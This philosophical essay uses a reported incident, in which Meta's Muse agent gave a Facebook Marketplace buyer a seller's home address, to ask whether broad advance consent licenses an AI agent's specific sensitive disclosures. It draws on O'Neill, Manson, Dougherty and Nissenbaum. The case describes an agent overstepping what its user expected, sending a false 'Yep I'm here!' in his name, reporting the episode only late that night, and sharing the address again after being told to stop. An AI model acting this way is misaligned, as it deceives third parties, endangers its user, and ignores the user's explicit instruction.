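# Does Broad Advance Consent License an AI Agent's Specific Sensitive Disclosures?

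## The question, and the case of an agent that gave out a home address

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as sending messages or filling in forms, without an instruction for each step. To do this it needs access to the person's accounts, which people usually grant at the start and in general terms, before anyone knows what the work will involve. Some of the agent's later actions disclose information about the person to someone else, and some of these disclosures are sensitive because they concern health, money, or where the person lives. The question is whether broad advance consent, the general permission given beforehand, licenses a particular sensitive disclosure that the person did not have in mind when they gave it.

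The problem is older than AI. Patients sign forms that let researchers use their tissue in studies nobody has designed yet, and customers accept terms of service that let a company share their data with unnamed partners. AI agents differ in that they write the disclosure themselves, in the user's name and sometimes within minutes of a stranger's request.

### The Muse case

Meta launched a personal agent named Muse on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can send email, book travel and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Late that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse struck a deal with a buyer for a computer keyboard, agreed to a pickup and gave out his home address when the buyer asked for it.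 Grantham-Philips (2026) reported the case for the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives a timeline based on screenshots Robb posted. The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. At 9:27 the buyer received a reply from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not there. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology, again from Robb's account, and offered to try another day. It did not report the episode to Robb until late that night. Robb told it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

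When Robb first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, he granted it "always allow" permissions, and the profile contained a pickup address he had supplied. Grantham-Philips writes that Robb later learned the disclosure resulted from those permissions. He had expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, whatever the setting, and he warned that other users could misjudge the extent of the access in the same way.

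That expectation had some basis. In its launch statement, Meta promises that Muse checks with the user before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase", and a reader could easily suppose that giving a stranger a home address counts as one. Meta also promises that users decide exactly how much access the agent gets, and choosing "always allow" is one way to decide. Someone who believed both promises might well expect Muse to check before sensitive actions under any setting.

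David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, replied on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this, writing that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had already turned up. On 28 September, Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Singleton's reply did not explain what had happened in Robb's case. The screenshots alone could not show whether Muse had overstepped a permission or acted on one it already had.

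Three weeks later, the Associated Press reported an explanation from Robb, who had by then discussed the episode with Meta. He pointed to a permission that Muse already had. The only error Meta acknowledged to the news agency concerned another item, for which Muse had apparently gone against an instruction by suggesting that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum price. No report identifies an instruction that Muse broke by giving out the address.

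The accounts also differ in smaller details. In the Associated Press version, the buyer stands outside Robb's house "late at night". According to the screenshots, he was at a building at 9:15 p.m., and Robb has said that the building has security. These details affect how dangerous the evening was, but not what Robb had permitted.

The statements from Robb and Meta may be compatible on that point. Muse could have properly asked for permission once, at set-up, and never asked about this sale. If so, Robb and Meta disagree about how much that permission covered.

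Robb accepts that he gave Muse permission, which makes his case more useful here than another complaint from the same weeks, in which the user and Meta disagree about whether any permission existed. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including messages, without his permission. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, answered that users must first switch on two separate settings, and Aten said he had granted neither.

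### How an agent comes to make a disclosure

An older chatbot answers one prompt at a time. An agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop, so it can take further steps while the user is away. On each pass, the model typically receives the task, any new messages and whatever data it can reach, and outputs a proposed next action, such as a reply to a buyer. Other software carries out the action, and the result becomes part of the input for the next pass.

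In Muse, a separate system called Sentinel allows the agent's proposed action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can grant permission to read without permission to write, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

A standing permission is a setting, such as "always allow", that lets an agent act repeatedly without asking. OpenAI's help page *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes one version. Before ChatGPT acts in a connected app, it may show a card that describes the proposed action. "Allow once" approves that action, while "Always allow" lets supported future actions through without further prompts. A user who presses "Always allow" therefore has a description of one action but approves an unknown number of others.

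OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" for actions that require additional safety review, which may include sharing sensitive personal, financial, health or identity information. The restriction is sensible, but it works only if the system detects the sensitive information. On its face, a message containing a home address is just another reply to a buyer, like "six o'clock is fine."

Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which makes the prompts less effective as a safeguard. Meta therefore designed Muse to seek approval for more sensitive actions and to proceed with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Robb's setting switched off the check for sensitive actions or whether the system rated a pickup address as low risk.

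Either way, Robb chose "always allow" before this buyer had asked where to come. The model later selected the recipient, wording and timing based on the conversation. An ordinary weather app that asks for a phone's location is different because its developers have already written the code that determines where the location goes, so a user could in principle find out before agreeing. Nobody can list in advance everywhere a general-purpose agent might send such information. Meta cautions that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions".

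Withdrawing the permission does not undo much either. Ebrahim Bagheri, who studies information systems at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen. This applies even more to an address that a buyer has read. Robb's new instruction could apply to the next pickup, and he later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but neither step undid the disclosure that had prompted it.

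### Specific, broad and blanket consent

Consent can be specific, broad or blanket, depending on how much the person describes in advance. Specific consent is consent to one described act or project, as when a seller tells an agent, "Send this buyer my address for a pickup at six on Sunday." Broad consent is a single consent to a described class of future acts, usually with stated limits and oversight. A seller might tell an agent to arrange pickups for all current listings, only in daylight and at the listed address, and to show the seller each arrangement before the buyer sets out. Blanket consent is a single consent to any future use, as when a user lets an agent use whatever it finds in any way.

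Robb's "always allow" fits none of these neatly. It was narrower than blanket consent because it applied to one service, but within that service, as far as the reports describe it, it set no limit on what Muse could tell buyers. Some oversight existed, since Meta says Muse shows users an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. But an audit trail protects only a user who looks at it in time, and Robb had handed over the listings so that he would not have to watch them. The classification matters because the usual defence of broad consent relies on its limits and oversight, so it does not cover a permission that lacks them, even if that permission is called broad.

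### Validity, scope and rightness

The complaint that Robb never agreed to this raises three separate questions. The first is validity, or whether the consent has any moral force, given what the person knew and how free they were. The second is scope, or which acts a valid consent permits. The third is whether the disclosure would have been right, all things considered, even if the user had permitted it.

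Suppose Robb could not have known from the screen that "always allow" let Muse do more than answer questions and haggle. His consent might then be invalid, at least for the part he could not have understood, even if the wording of the setting clearly covered his address. The fault would lie in how Meta obtained the permission.

If Robb did understand well enough that he was letting an agent speak for him, then his consent counts, and the question is what it covered. He had supplied his pickup address for use on Marketplace, and a pickup address is meant to be given to people collecting an item. A human assistant told to sell the keyboard might have given it out without hesitating. But sellers ordinarily decide who comes to their door and when, and Robb assumed that he would make both decisions. Whether that unspoken assumption narrows his consent depends on whether the scope of consent is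 set by what the person meant, what the words say, or what the other party could reasonably take them to mean.

Even valid consent to share the address would not have made it right for Muse to send it. Facebook recommends that buyers and sellers meet in a public, well-lit place and keep their home addresses private, according to Motor1's *Reached Right Into My Car*, although Robb's profile also held a pickup address. Muse sent a stranger to a home where nobody was expecting him, then assured him that somebody was in. Robb's permission could not have resolved the buyer's own grievance about that false reply. Robb said that the outcome could have been far worse if the stranger had gone to the home of someone more vulnerable. That person might have pressed the same button with the same understanding, so the danger can be greater even when the consent is the same.

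A disclosure can also be right when the user has refused consent. If a user told an agent never to reveal her address and then collapsed while dictating a message to it, most people would think the agent did the right thing by giving the address to the ambulance service.

The discussion so far concerns information about the user, but the data subject, the person the information is about, may be someone else. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent that reads a user's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, though they may never have agreed to it. One convenience Meta advertises is that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. A user who validly consents to disclosures about herself may still have no standing to consent to the disclosure of a friend's allergy.

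### Two invented disclosures

The Marketplace sale raises several problems at once, because it involved a stranger, a late hour and a false message. In two simpler, invented cases, a user has given an agent standing permission to read her calendar and send messages on her behalf.

In the restaurant case, she asks the agent to book a table for Friday. The restaurant asks for a name, and the agent gives hers.

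In the clinic case, her employer writes to ask why she missed work on Tuesday. The agent searches her calendar, finds an appointment at a clinic, and replies that she was there.

The same permission setting allowed both messages. Both are true, each answers a direct question, and she had specifically approved neither. Hardly anyone would object to the first, because a restaurant needs some name to hold a table and she would have expected it to ask. The second gives health information, taken from an entry she made to remind herself of an appointment, to someone with power over her job. If she had seen the question, she might have written "a personal matter" or asked for a day to reply. Unlike the permission setting, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers an obvious way to distinguish the two messages, because it judges a flow of information by the norms of its social context.

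Robb's address falls between them. A buyer cannot collect a keyboard without knowing where to go, so the sale required a location, much as the booking required a name. But the location did not have to be his home, and he had expected to decide when to give out his address.

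## Whether consent in general terms permits particular acts

Robb pressed a button that covered a whole class of messages, and Muse then sent one of them. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the screen offered two options, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". The second let Muse answer all his future Marketplace messages with the information he had provided, including the address he had entered for pickup. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that the permission covered a reply template with the address already in it. Robb says he learned this only when he went through the activity with Meta.

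He had therefore consented in general terms before the particular act. Philosophers of consent disagree about how far general consent permits particular acts.

### O'Neill's argument from opacity

The Cambridge philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the most sceptical answer. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she starts from the premise that consent is a propositional attitude, which means that, like believing or hoping, it is directed at a statement. Such attitudes are referentially opaque, meaning that a true sentence about one of them can become false when we replace one description of a thing with another description of the same thing.

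Suppose Anna knows that the woman in flat 4 plays the cello, but has no idea that the woman is her new boss. It does not follow that Anna knows her new boss plays the cello. Many other relations are transparent, meaning that they hold however the person is described. If Anna passed the woman in flat 4 on the stairs, she passed her new boss, whether she realized it or not.

O'Neill's argument runs as follows:

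1. People consent to an act under some description of it.
2. A person can accept one description without accepting another that is equally true of the act, or that follows from the first, because she may not see the connection.
3. Consent to a description therefore does not automatically carry over to its logical implications, to the consequences of the act, or to the act's more specific aspects.
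4. Consent makes legitimate only what the person consented to.
5. People consent, in an informed and free way, to rather little, so consent makes rather little legitimate.

In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill illustrates the argument with events at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. Some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill argues that, as a point of logic, the parents were right, because consent to the removal of tissue does not imply consent to the removal of organs, even though organs are made of tissue. The same is true of consequences, so a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not thereby consented to receiving the bad news.

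The Marketplace sale fits this pattern. Robb accepted the description "Muse answers my Marketplace messages". Telling a stranger where he lives is one way to answer a buyer who asks where to come, but Robb had not accepted the act described that way. Muse later gave him an explanation, which the Guardian quotes. Robb had supplied a pickup location and separately approved automatic replies, and Muse had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to put the address into replies. A language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what happened inside the system, and David Singleton, the Meta executive who had contacted Robb, said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Still, the explanation describes the inference O'Neill rejects, which derives a person's agreement to one thing from their agreement to two others.

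Meta could answer that Robb implied his consent by leaving the setting on. O'Neill objects that this kind of answer could count a person as having agreed to everything she doesn't protest against. People stay silent because they haven't noticed, because they are idle or cynical, or because objecting would cause them trouble. Robb did not know that the buyer existed, so his silence that evening is not evidence of what he accepted.

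No description of an act is complete, so O'Neill's argument does not support requiring users to give specific consent to each message, and she does not draw that conclusion. Even the instruction "send this buyer my address for a pickup at six on Sunday" omits that the buyer will bring his wife and daughter, as Robb's buyer did, or that the address will stay in his message history. If consent covered only what its wording states, neither the specific instruction nor a general one would permit the disclosure. O'Neill accepts this and calls wholly specific consent an illusion.

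She thinks consent should serve a narrower purpose, which is to give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. For that, people need a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. Where large systems hold personal data, she expects individuals to be able to give only the most general consent, which she equates with "minimally informed" consent. Much of the justification must then come from other sources, including public approval of the system and simple ways for people to check what happens to their data.

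### Manson on permission that is open but bounded

O'Neill's fourth step, that consent makes legitimate only what the person consented to, is ambiguous. "What the person consented to" could mean either the description the person accepted or the acts that fit it. Neil Manson's *The Scope of Consent* gives grounds for the second reading. Manson, a philosopher at Lancaster University, wrote a book on informed consent with O'Neill, and he does not present his essay as a rebuttal of her, but it does supply a reply to this step.

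Manson points out that people always consent without knowing every detail of what they are consenting to. Someone who lends a friend her car does not know whether the friend will turn left or right at a given junction, and the friend has no duty to phone her at each one. In this sense, he writes, all consent is "broad" consent. It still has limits. A shopper who asks for five red apples lets the shopkeeper choose which ones, but has not asked for green apples or for five million. Manson calls this feature "open-but-bounded" and finds it in communication generally. He applies the same reasoning to people who give samples for research without knowing which studies will use them.

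His main example is a blood test. A clinician asks to take blood, the patient agrees, and the clinician uses a syringe made in Scotland. The patient did not know where the syringe was made, so she did not agree to the use of a Scottish syringe and cannot have intended to permit one in particular. Yet nobody thinks the clinician needed further permission.

Manson explains this by distinguishing agreeing from permitting. Agreement is opaque in the way O'Neill describes, because nobody can agree to something they don't know about. But a person can permit an act that in fact involves a Scottish syringe without agreeing to it under that description. To use the earlier example, permitting is more like passing someone on the stairs than like knowing that she plays the cello.

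The likeness cannot be complete, or agreeing to a blood test would permit whatever the clinician chose to do while taking blood. Manson therefore needs to explain why the syringe's origin doesn't affect the patient's consent. He denies that the whole explanation is that she would have made the same decision had she known, because people can regret a valid consent. Someone may agree to casual sex and then wish she had refused because the other person pesters her for weeks afterwards. She would have refused had she known, but she did consent. This counts against the simplest form of Robb's complaint, which is that he would never have pressed "Allow Always" had he known what would happen. If that is true, it shows that he regrets pressing it, but it does not by itself show that his permission excluded his address.

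Manson's own explanation relies on background norms. He borrows it from criminal law, where a guilty mind concerns the features of an act that make it wrong, such as puncturing someone's skin. Nobody may do that to another person without consent, so the patient must know that the clinician will do it and must intend to allow it. No norm forbids using things made in Scotland, so not knowing that the syringe was made there doesn't change what she has permitted.

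Some facts about Muse's message, such as its length or the server that carried it, are like the syringe's origin, but its disclosure of Robb's home address to a stranger is not. Receptionists, employers and school secretaries ordinarily refuse to give out a person's home address because they need that person's permission. Meta therefore cannot dismiss Robb's ignorance of the disclosure by saying that all consent involves ignorance of something.

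This does not settle the case for Robb, since he had typed in a pickup address and clearly expected some buyer to receive it. The message can be described as giving a buyer the pickup location, which Robb seems to have intended at some point in a sale. It can also be described as bringing a stranger to his building without his knowledge, which he did not intend and which normally requires the resident's agreement. On Manson's account, the permission probably covered giving the address to a buyer whose offer Robb had approved, but not this disclosure.

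In another of Manson's examples, B asks to kiss A, who says yes, and B leaves the room and comes back twenty years later for the kiss. Nobody stated a time limit, but their shared understanding included one. "Allow Always" removes that kind of limit. It specifies how often and for how long Muse may reply, but not what the replies may contain.

Manson then supposes that the blood-test patient has a phobia of Scottish things. If she tells the clinician, the clinician may not use a Scottish syringe. If she could easily say so but stays silent, and the clinician uses one, theorists who locate consent in the mind hold that the clinician wrongs her, though perhaps blamelessly, while those who think consent requires a public act hold that the clinician does not. Manson leaves this dispute open, but he suggests that in ordinary communication, whoever departs from the shared background should tell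 the other party.

Robb's unstated wish was more ordinary than the silent patient's. He wanted Muse to ask him before arranging a visit, and wanting to know before a stranger comes to one's home is very common, whereas the patient's restriction is strange. Meta could still compare the two, because Robb could have typed his wish into the chat and did not. But Meta had promised checks before sensitive actions. If anyone departed from the shared background, it was Meta, which should have spoken up because it designed a reply permission that included home visits.

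Manson allows some people to refuse to negotiate the terms of consent. If one donor sets a prejudiced and unworkable condition, a medical researcher with many potential donors may offer only a choice between consenting and refusing. A company whose agent has three million downloads, the Guardian's figure for Muse, cannot negotiate with each user either. But it has less need to, because software can store a condition such as "ask me before anyone comes over" for every user who wants it.

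### Three accounts of what sets the limits

Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list" (quoted in Sataua 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*). The keys may open rooms the helper has no permission to enter, and a short list will not mention every room. Manson looks to the person's intentions and to background norms, but he leaves it unclear what happens when a private intention conflicts with what the other party could see.

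The philosopher Tom Dougherty takes up that conflict in a book also called *The Scope of Consent*. Elise Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* explains the book's three competing accounts with an invented example. In it, she tells a friend they may stay at her summer home while she is away, and the question is whether the friend may bring a dog.

On the intention account, an act is within the scope of Woodard's consent if and only if she intends to release the friend from the duty not to do it. The argument for this view is that consent matters because it lets people control their own moral boundaries, and a person has little control if her consent can cover more than she intended.

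The successful communication account requires that Woodard intend to permit the dog and also that the friend correctly recognize that intention from what she says or does. Supporters argue that a person does not really control what others do unless they act because she permitted it. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, recounts a case from the book that makes private willingness seem insufficient. An anarchist is happy for anyone to use his car but has never told anyone. A joyrider who breaks into the car and drives it away still acts without his consent.

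Dougherty rejects both accounts because they make the owner's intention necessary for consent. Suppose Woodard tells a friend, "Please, bring your dog!", believing the dog is a golden retriever. It is actually a Labrador, and she privately wants no Labradors in the house. Dougherty holds that she has still consented to the Labrador, because the public meaning of her words overrides her private intention.

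Dougherty's own account is evidential. Consent matters, on this view, because the person who receives it can point to it when justifying an act to the person who gave it, so its scope depends on evidence that both can appeal to. The due diligence principle states the condition exactly. An act falls within the scope of a person's consent at a given time if and only if three things hold:

- The person has given consent and has not revoked it.
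- The reliable evidence already available sufficiently supports the interpretation that the person intends the consent to apply to this act.
- The enhanced evidence, meaning the evidence that the other party would have after making the inquiries that duty requires, also sufficiently supports that interpretation.

Evidence is reliable when both parties must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can include conventions, the setting, past dealings and knowledge of the person's character, and no source automatically outranks the others. How strong the evidence must be depends partly on what would happen if the other party misunderstood. The duty to investigate can be light, as in Woodard's example, where the friend can simply ask about the dog.

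On this principle, an agent booking a restaurant table can give the user's name without asking her. But it should ask before telling her employer that she was at a clinic, because a mistaken disclosure could do her serious harm and answering would take her only a few seconds.

### The accounts applied to the Marketplace sale

Dougherty's examples involve two people, while Robb pressed a button in an app. It is doubtful that Muse can receive consent in the sense these accounts require. The natural recipient is Meta, which wrote the on-screen text and designed the software that acts on the answer. The table shows what each account implies about disclosing the address in four versions of the case, two of them invented.

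| Version of the case | Intention | Successful communication | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb's own version: he expects to approve each sale, and nothing on the screen corrects him | Outside the consent | Outside | Probably outside |
| The screen states that Muse will send the address to any buyer who asks, and the user agrees without reading it | Outside | Outside | Probably inside |
| The user means buyers to have the address, but the screen mentions only questions about the item | Inside | Outside | Outside |
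| The user has told Muse to stop giving out the address | Outside | Outside | Outside |

If Robb's version is accurate, all three accounts support him, though the third less firmly. He had entered the address for pickups, and buyers need to know where to go, so Meta had real evidence that he meant Muse to share it. But sellers ordinarily decide when someone may come, and Meta had promised checks. A notification would have resolved the matter before the buyer set out, and Robb would have said no, or at least not yet. Since a mistake would send a stranger to his home, Meta had a duty to find out whether he wanted the address shared.

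Asking for permission at set-up counts as an inquiry, but what Meta learned from it depends on what the screen showed. If Robb saw the reply template with his address in it and pressed "Allow Always", Meta had good evidence that he agreed to this particular disclosure. If he saw only a request for permission to answer messages, Meta had asked a general question and learned little about whether he would agree to share his address.

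The accounts disagree most about the careless user in the second row. She never intended to permit the disclosure, so on the first two accounts it falls outside her consent, although Meta might not be to blame for believing she had consented. On Dougherty's account, she is like the owner who said "bring your dog" while privately excluding Labradors, and Meta can point to a clear statement and a deliberate press of a button.

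Even then the button is only one piece of evidence. Suppose this user's inbox contains messages about a former partner who has been following her. On Woodard's reading of Dougherty, evidence can count as available even if the recipient of consent is unaware of it. An agent with access to the inbox would then have strong evidence that she does not want strangers, or people who may be posing as strangers, to learn where she lives. It becomes harder for the company behind an agent to rely on a setting alone as the agent gains access to more information.

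The user in the third row resembles the anarchist with the car. She has the intention, but nobody could have inferred it from her choice. The due diligence principle excludes the disclosure, even though she would have agreed to it if asked, because the evidence available beforehand must also support the interpretation.

The last version also happened. Robb told the Guardian that after the failed sale he ordered Muse not to share his address, and that five people still received it when his friends tried the agent out. The theories do not differ on this case. An objection also has to meet fewer conditions than consent does. *Contentment is not consent*, a legal article about disabled people's liberty, argues that a refusal has force even when the person could not have given valid consent. By the same reasoning, Robb did not need to understand how Muse's permissions worked for his instruction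 to bind Meta.

### Objections to the due diligence principle

Woodard's most practical objection is that the principle gives little guidance. To apply it, a person must decide which evidence the other party must reasonably accept, without a definition of "reasonably". She must also weigh the stakes against the burden of investigating, and combine conventions, context, history and personality into one judgement. Philosophers can stipulate most of these facts in their examples, but the parties to a real dispute disagree about them.

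Robb and Meta could both appeal to the same principle. Meta could protest, like the recipient of consent Woodard imagines, that it was Robb's duty to disclose such specific preferences. Robb could reply that it was Meta's duty to ask. Under that principle, their disagreement at least depends on facts that someone could check, such as the wording of the screen and the usual practice of sellers.

The objection is weaker when asking is easy, since an agent in doubt can ask the user instead of reconstructing the user's personality. But Meta's executives worry that users approve requests by reflex. Such approvals are poor evidence of what a user intends, so an agent that asked about everything would gradually lose the benefit of asking. The principle offers no rule for choosing which doubts to ask about.

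Woodard also suspects that Dougherty confuses the scope of consent with blamelessness. A defender of the intention account can say that the owner never consented to the Labrador, but that the friend isn't to blame for bringing it because he or she had good reason to think the owner had. Woodard finds her own intuitions too coarse to decide which description is right, and complains that many of Dougherty's cases are contrived.

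The distinction matters to an agent's user. The company has not wronged her by making a disclosure she consented to. If the disclosure was outside her consent, the company has gone beyond limits that were hers to set, even if it was blameless, and it may owe her an apology and help with the results. Singleton's finding of no breach shows that the privacy controls worked as Meta understood them, but not whether Robb had permitted the disclosures they allowed.

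Dougherty holds that nobody can consent by accident, yet allows that consent can cover things the person never meant to permit. Woodard also asks why people should control whether they consent but not what they consent to. For example, a user chooses whether to press the button that grants a standing permission, but on Dougherty's view, what she permits depends on evidence she may never have considered.

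Ichikawa raises a different objection to Dougherty's principle. In one of Dougherty's cases, a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor ought to make sure that the patient understood. Ichikawa agrees that the doctor should check, but denies that the check determines what the patient consented to. He argues that Dougherty's principle has "quite a strange result": if the doctor studied the patient's way of speaking and became confident of the meaning, the consent would then cover a biopsy, even though the patient had done nothing more.

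Ichikawa prefers to treat the duty to check as separate from whether consent was given. Suppose you ask to use my back yard for a small gathering while I am away. I nod and say yes, but a passing train drowns out my words and I hurry off. Ichikawa holds that I did consent, but that you should still check, because I might have attached a condition you could not hear. If you go ahead without checking, you are careless about my rights but do not violate them.

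Suppose a user presses "Allow Always" on a vaguely worded screen and fully intends Muse to give buyers her address. On Dougherty's principle, the disclosure goes beyond her consent unless the evidence was good enough. On Ichikawa's view, she permitted it, and the company took a risk that happened to turn out well. Ichikawa's description is more natural, because the user has lost no privacy she wanted to keep, though she has good reason not to trust the agent with the next decision. On both views, the right thing to do beforehand is to ask.

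### Waiving the right to be asked

Some users know that they cannot foresee everything an agent will do, but would rather accept some unwelcome surprises than approve every message. If they may waive the right to be asked about each disclosure, a general permission could cover particular ones.

Some patients similarly ask their doctors to skip the details and decide for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out the argument for respecting this. Informed consent is the patient's right, not her duty, and if its purpose is to serve her autonomy, she should be able to give it up autonomously. But bioethicists usually disapprove of giving a doctor carte blanche, and some rights seem impossible to give away. Nobody can sell herself into slavery, and perhaps nobody can validly agree to join a clinical trial that she may never leave. According to the entry, it is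 easier to accept "waiveable waivers", in which a patient leaves decisions to someone else until she asks to take them back.

O'Neill's argument also applies to waivers, because a person waives something under a description. Someone who waives being asked about routine replies has not obviously waived being asked before the agent tells a stranger where she lives. A waiver therefore has its own scope, so a company cannot use one to avoid the problem of scope altogether.

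*Contentment is not consent* describes a further principle of Dougherty's, that consent is valid only if the person is in a sufficiently good position to decide, which requires understanding the risks, the benefits and the alternatives. For a user who waives being asked about future disclosures, it is more sensible to require that she understand the risk of not being asked. If she had to understand every disclosure in advance, the waiver would be pointless. She should know, for example, that the agent may give her address to people she has never heard of and that she may find out only afterwards, but she does not need to know their names. O'Neill allows for this when she says that a patient who decides on limited information, with more available on request, has judged that it was enough and has not been deceived.

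Above all, the user must know that she is waiving something. Robb's choice doesn't meet this condition, so it can't be treated as a waiver. He knew that replies would go out without a fresh prompt each time, but he thought he would still approve offers. At most, he gave up being asked about answers to enquiries and kept the right to be asked about deals and visits.

The alternatives matter too. A seller offered only "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always" may choose the second just because she is tired of approving replies such as "still available". That is not coercion, which philosophers usually define as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she consents. But if the screen also offered to send routine answers automatically and ask before sharing an address, choosing "Allow Always" would be much stronger evidence of what she wanted.

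She must also be able to take the waiver back, as O'Neill's account of consent requires. O'Neill concedes that some acts cannot be undone. A patient can stop chemotherapy, but she cannot have her appendix put back. Disclosing an address is also irreversible, so a waiver that covers such disclosures needs a clearer explanation at the start. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the case for demanding consent procedures likewise grows with the risk and impact of an intervention and with how little supervision the practitioner has.

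Finally, a user can waive only her own rights. As Manson observes, a parent can permit treatment of her own child but not of somebody else's. Likewise, a user cannot waive a friend's right to keep an allergy private. Disclosing the allergy may still be right. O'Neill notes that patients routinely tell doctors about their relatives' illnesses without the relatives' consent, and that requiring consent would often be impractical. But the justification must then come from the reasons for the disclosure, not from the user's waiver.

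A seller could meet all these conditions by telling the agent, "Give my address to any buyer who agrees to the full price, at any hour, and don't check with me until I tell you to stop." If she understood the risk and a stranger then rang her bell at nine in the evening, she might well regret the arrangement, but she could not complain that the agent had exceeded it.

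## Privacy as the norms of a social context

Philosophers of consent ask what a person permitted, whereas Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, asks whether personal information moved in the way the people involved could rightly expect. On Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a user's permission is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to respect that user's privacy.

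### The five parameters of a flow

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) used the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public. Anyone in a street can see who walks down it, so if privacy just means secrecy, it is hard to explain the objection to recording people there. The paper drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life consists of separate spheres with their own standards of justice. Information that belongs in one sphere may not belong in another. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not of one's salary.

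Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010) develops this into a full theory. A context is a structured social setting, such as health care or voting, with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. Some of the norms govern how personal information may flow, and privacy consists in flows that follow them. A complete norm specifies five parameters:

- The **sender** passes the information on.
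- The **recipient** gets it.
- The **data subject** is the person it is about.
- The **information type** is the kind of fact, such as a diagnosis or a school grade.
- The **transmission principle** is the condition under which the information may pass, such as "in confidence" or "with the subject's consent".

Nissenbaum (2013) describes information flows with a template: information of some type about a data subject passes from a sender to a recipient under a transmission principle. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, applies this template to a mortgage application. A credit bureau sends the applicant's credit report to a bank, on the condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. The parties are identified by their roles, such as applicant and bank, because a fact may be appropriate to share with a bank but not with a neighbour.

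Changing one parameter can be enough to break a norm. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the example of a video camera in a public place. People in a street can see who is looking at them, but not who is watching through the camera. The camera therefore changes the transmission principle, which used to be reciprocity, even if any passer-by could see the same people, as the camera's defenders argue.

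### Consent as one condition among several

In this theory, consent is one of several transmission principles. Some norms let information pass only if the data subject agrees, while others let it pass because the recipient needs it, has a right to it, has paid for it or has given similar information in return. The required consent may also come from someone other than the data subject. Nissenbaum cites a US health privacy rule under which a patient may see her own psychotherapy notes only if her psychiatrist approves. She argues that people who define privacy as control over one's information mistake one aspect of the right to privacy for the whole of it.

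A flow of information can therefore be proper without consent. Nissenbaum (2011) observes in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that patients accept their doctor sharing information with specialists as needed. Doctors must also report certain diseases to public health officials, whatever the patient prefers, and Nissenbaum considers this acceptable because it serves the purposes of health care. The same reasoning applies to an agent that gives an ambulance crew the address of a user who has collapsed.

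Consent can also fail to make a flow proper. Nissenbaum criticizes the usual "notice and choice" rules as purely procedural, because a company can satisfy them whatever it does, as long as it tells people and lets them refuse. Consent supplies at most the transmission principle, so the recipient or the type of information may still be wrong. Ballot secrecy, for example, protects voters from pressure and retaliation, and it also protects the election. If a voter's agent could send her employer a photograph of her ballot whenever she consented, employers could start asking voters for consent.

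### The clinic message, parameter by parameter

The table compares the hypothetical clinic message, in which an agent tells the user's employer why she missed work on Tuesday, with the restaurant booking and the standing permission that allowed both.

| Parameter | Restaurant booking | Message to the employer | What the permission specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, for a customer | The agent, for an employee | The agent |
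| Recipient | The restaurant | Her employer | Nothing |
| Data subject | The user, as a customer | The user, as an employee and a patient | Anyone in the calendar |
| Information type | Her name | Where she was, and so that she sought medical care | Anything in the calendar |
| Transmission principle | The restaurant needs a name to hold the table | The employer asked, and the agent answered without telling her | The user's permission, given once |

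At many workplaces, the norm for a short absence is roughly that the employer may ask for a reason and the employee decides how much medical detail to give, unless a law or contract requires more. An employee who writes "I was at the clinic" follows this norm. The agent's message broke it, even if it used the same words, because the employee had not decided to tell her employer. He was entitled to some explanation, so the message mainly violated the transmission principle, which left the amount of medical detail up to her.

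Small changes to the case show that the other parameters matter too. If the clinic's receptionist had written to ask whether the user was coming on Tuesday, the agent could have confirmed it without raising a privacy problem. If the employer had phoned the clinic and the receptionist had confirmed the visit, the receptionist would have broken a duty of confidentiality that the user does not have about her own appointments. And if the calendar entry had said "dentist", few employees would have minded the disclosure much.

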